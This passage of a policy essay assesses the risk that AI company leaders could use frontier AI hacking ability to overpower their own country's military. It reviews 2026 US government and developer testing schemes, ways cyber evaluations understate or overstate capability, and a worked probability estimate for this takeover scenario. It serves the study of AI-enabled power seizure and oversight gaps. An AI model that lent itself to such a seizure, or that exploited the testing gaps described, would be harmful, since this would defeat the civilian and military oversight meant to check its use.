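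The experts were badly wrong about the date, but their conditional answer was useful because governments could use it to judge in advance how much a particular test result should worry them. Assessors could ask similar questions about coups. For instance, officers might estimate how likely a brigade would be to stay in its barracks if it lost all its networks for six hours. Nobody could check most of these estimates, so they would deserve less trust than forecasts by people who regularly learn whether they were right.

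### Who does the testing

In the United States, the most important scheme comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (which protects civilian government networks) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

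Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and may never learn the result.

The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on 1 September for information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

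Axios's *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. The framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define a national security risk. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible.

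An assessor of premise 2 would want logs of that kind. But they would cover at most 30 days near the end of a model's development, and company leaders could have been using earlier versions for months. A scheme designed to address exclusive access would start logging when a developer first used the model internally.

The scheme's current status is unclear. In late August, according to Defense One, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models but did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased one. If VandeHei's December report of rejected models is right, the government is already testing models before release and exercising more power over developers than the order describes.

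The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres funded by the government, not by AI developers, should assess the standards. This would help catch mistakes, but would protect less against a plot by officials, because the centres it names already work for the agencies concerned. Experts who answered to the legislature would protect better against such a plot.

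National institutes publish more. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. In June, however, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. AISI has published a joint assessment with CAISI that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. This helps in judging what outsiders could do, but reveals little about the models an American executive would use.

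Developers also test models under their own rules, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares its members' thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most depend on whether a model would greatly help people with little expertise or could carry out a whole attack by itself. One of Meta's also depends on whether a model can exploit critical flaws before defenders find and repair them. The thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. A company's own leaders, with elite engineers and enormous computing power, would fall into that category, so a developer could follow its rules and never examine the danger from its own executives.

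### How results mislead

Testing AI with a limited computing budget makes it look weaker than it is. AISI acknowledges that its token limit and its simple supporting software both lower models' scores. Testing only released models has a similar effect, because insiders may already have better ones.

A test cannot show which model is strongest once every model passes it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, and its successor solved it in every completed run with their safeguards switched off. The range therefore cannot show how much harder a network either Astra model could take over.

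A perfect score can also make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model succeeds in ten runs out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as about 74 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.05 to the power of 1/10). At that rate, a model attacking ten separate networks would break into all of them only about 5 per cent of the time.

Other errors make AI look stronger than it is. Models may have seen the answers in training or may look them up during the test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues threw out one run in which the AI captured 19 of 27 flags. It had found published solutions online, and they could verify only 14 of the captures. Tests that supply source code or a starting point inside the network also remove obstacles a real attacker would face.

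Secrecy can make AI capabilities look weaker or stronger than they are. An agency may hide a successful test because it reveals a weakness, or a failed one because it is embarrassing. Officials who want more money or new powers have reason to mention the most frightening results, while companies close to releasing a product have reason to mention the most reassuring ones.

Public tests probably understate how well the best AI can hack (premise 1) and overstate how easily it could paralyse a military that was fighting back (premises 3 and 5). These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different premises.

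### A worked assessment

Suppose that at some point in the next ten years, the leaders of an AI company try to overpower their own country's military by hacking it. The table gives an invented range for the chance that each premise holds, along with the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom, which shows how uncertain the assessor is.

| Premise | Illustrative range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
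| 1. AI surpasses the best human teams | 60–95% | 1.6 |
| 2. The group has exclusive access | 10–50% | 5 |
| 3. The capability has military effect | 5–40% | 8 |
| 4. The effect overpowers the armed forces | 5–40% | 8 |
| 5. The state cannot respond in time | 20–70% | 3.5 |

Multiplying the low figures gives

0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00003,

or about 1 in 33,000. Multiplying the high figures gives

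0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.053,

or about 5 per cent. The high answer is nearly 1,800 times the low one, so the calculation is almost useless as a forecast.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is correct only if the premises are independent, or if each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. Neither is usually true when people estimate each premise separately. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI progress becomes extremely fast, and that this would make every premise more likely.

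| Premise | Very fast progress (20% chance) | Slower progress (80% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 28% |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 30% | 42% |

All the averages fall within the original ranges, and multiplying them gives about 0.4 per cent. But the premises tend to hold together. With very fast progress, all five hold 26 per cent of the time (1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9). With slower progress, they hold only 0.03 per cent of the time. The true chance is therefore

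0.2 × 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.052,

or about 5 per cent, some 14 times as high as the product of the averages. Nearly all of the risk comes from the one case in five in which progress is very fast.

That conclusion depends on faster AI progress making all five premises more likely. If premises 3 and 4 stay at 20 per cent however fast AI improves, the chance falls from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

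Dependence between the premises can also reduce the risk. If AI does well enough in tests to alarm the government, the armed forces may repair their networks and practise working without them. In that case, the truth of premise 1 would make premises 3 and 5 less likely.

The product has other faults as a forecast. It doesn't account for the chance that nobody tries, and it covers only one group and one path to power. The five premises may also leave out an obstacle, or an easier route that no one has thought of.

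The estimate is more useful for deciding what to measure. Settling premise 1 completely would shrink the gap between the high and low answers only from about 1,800-fold to 1,100-fold, while settling premise 3 would shrink it to about 220-fold. Yet most public testing is about premise 1. The next large testing budget would be better spent on a controlled exercise that cuts a brigade's networks for a day without warning, to see which orders still get through, how quickly the soldiers notice false ones and how long they take to recover.
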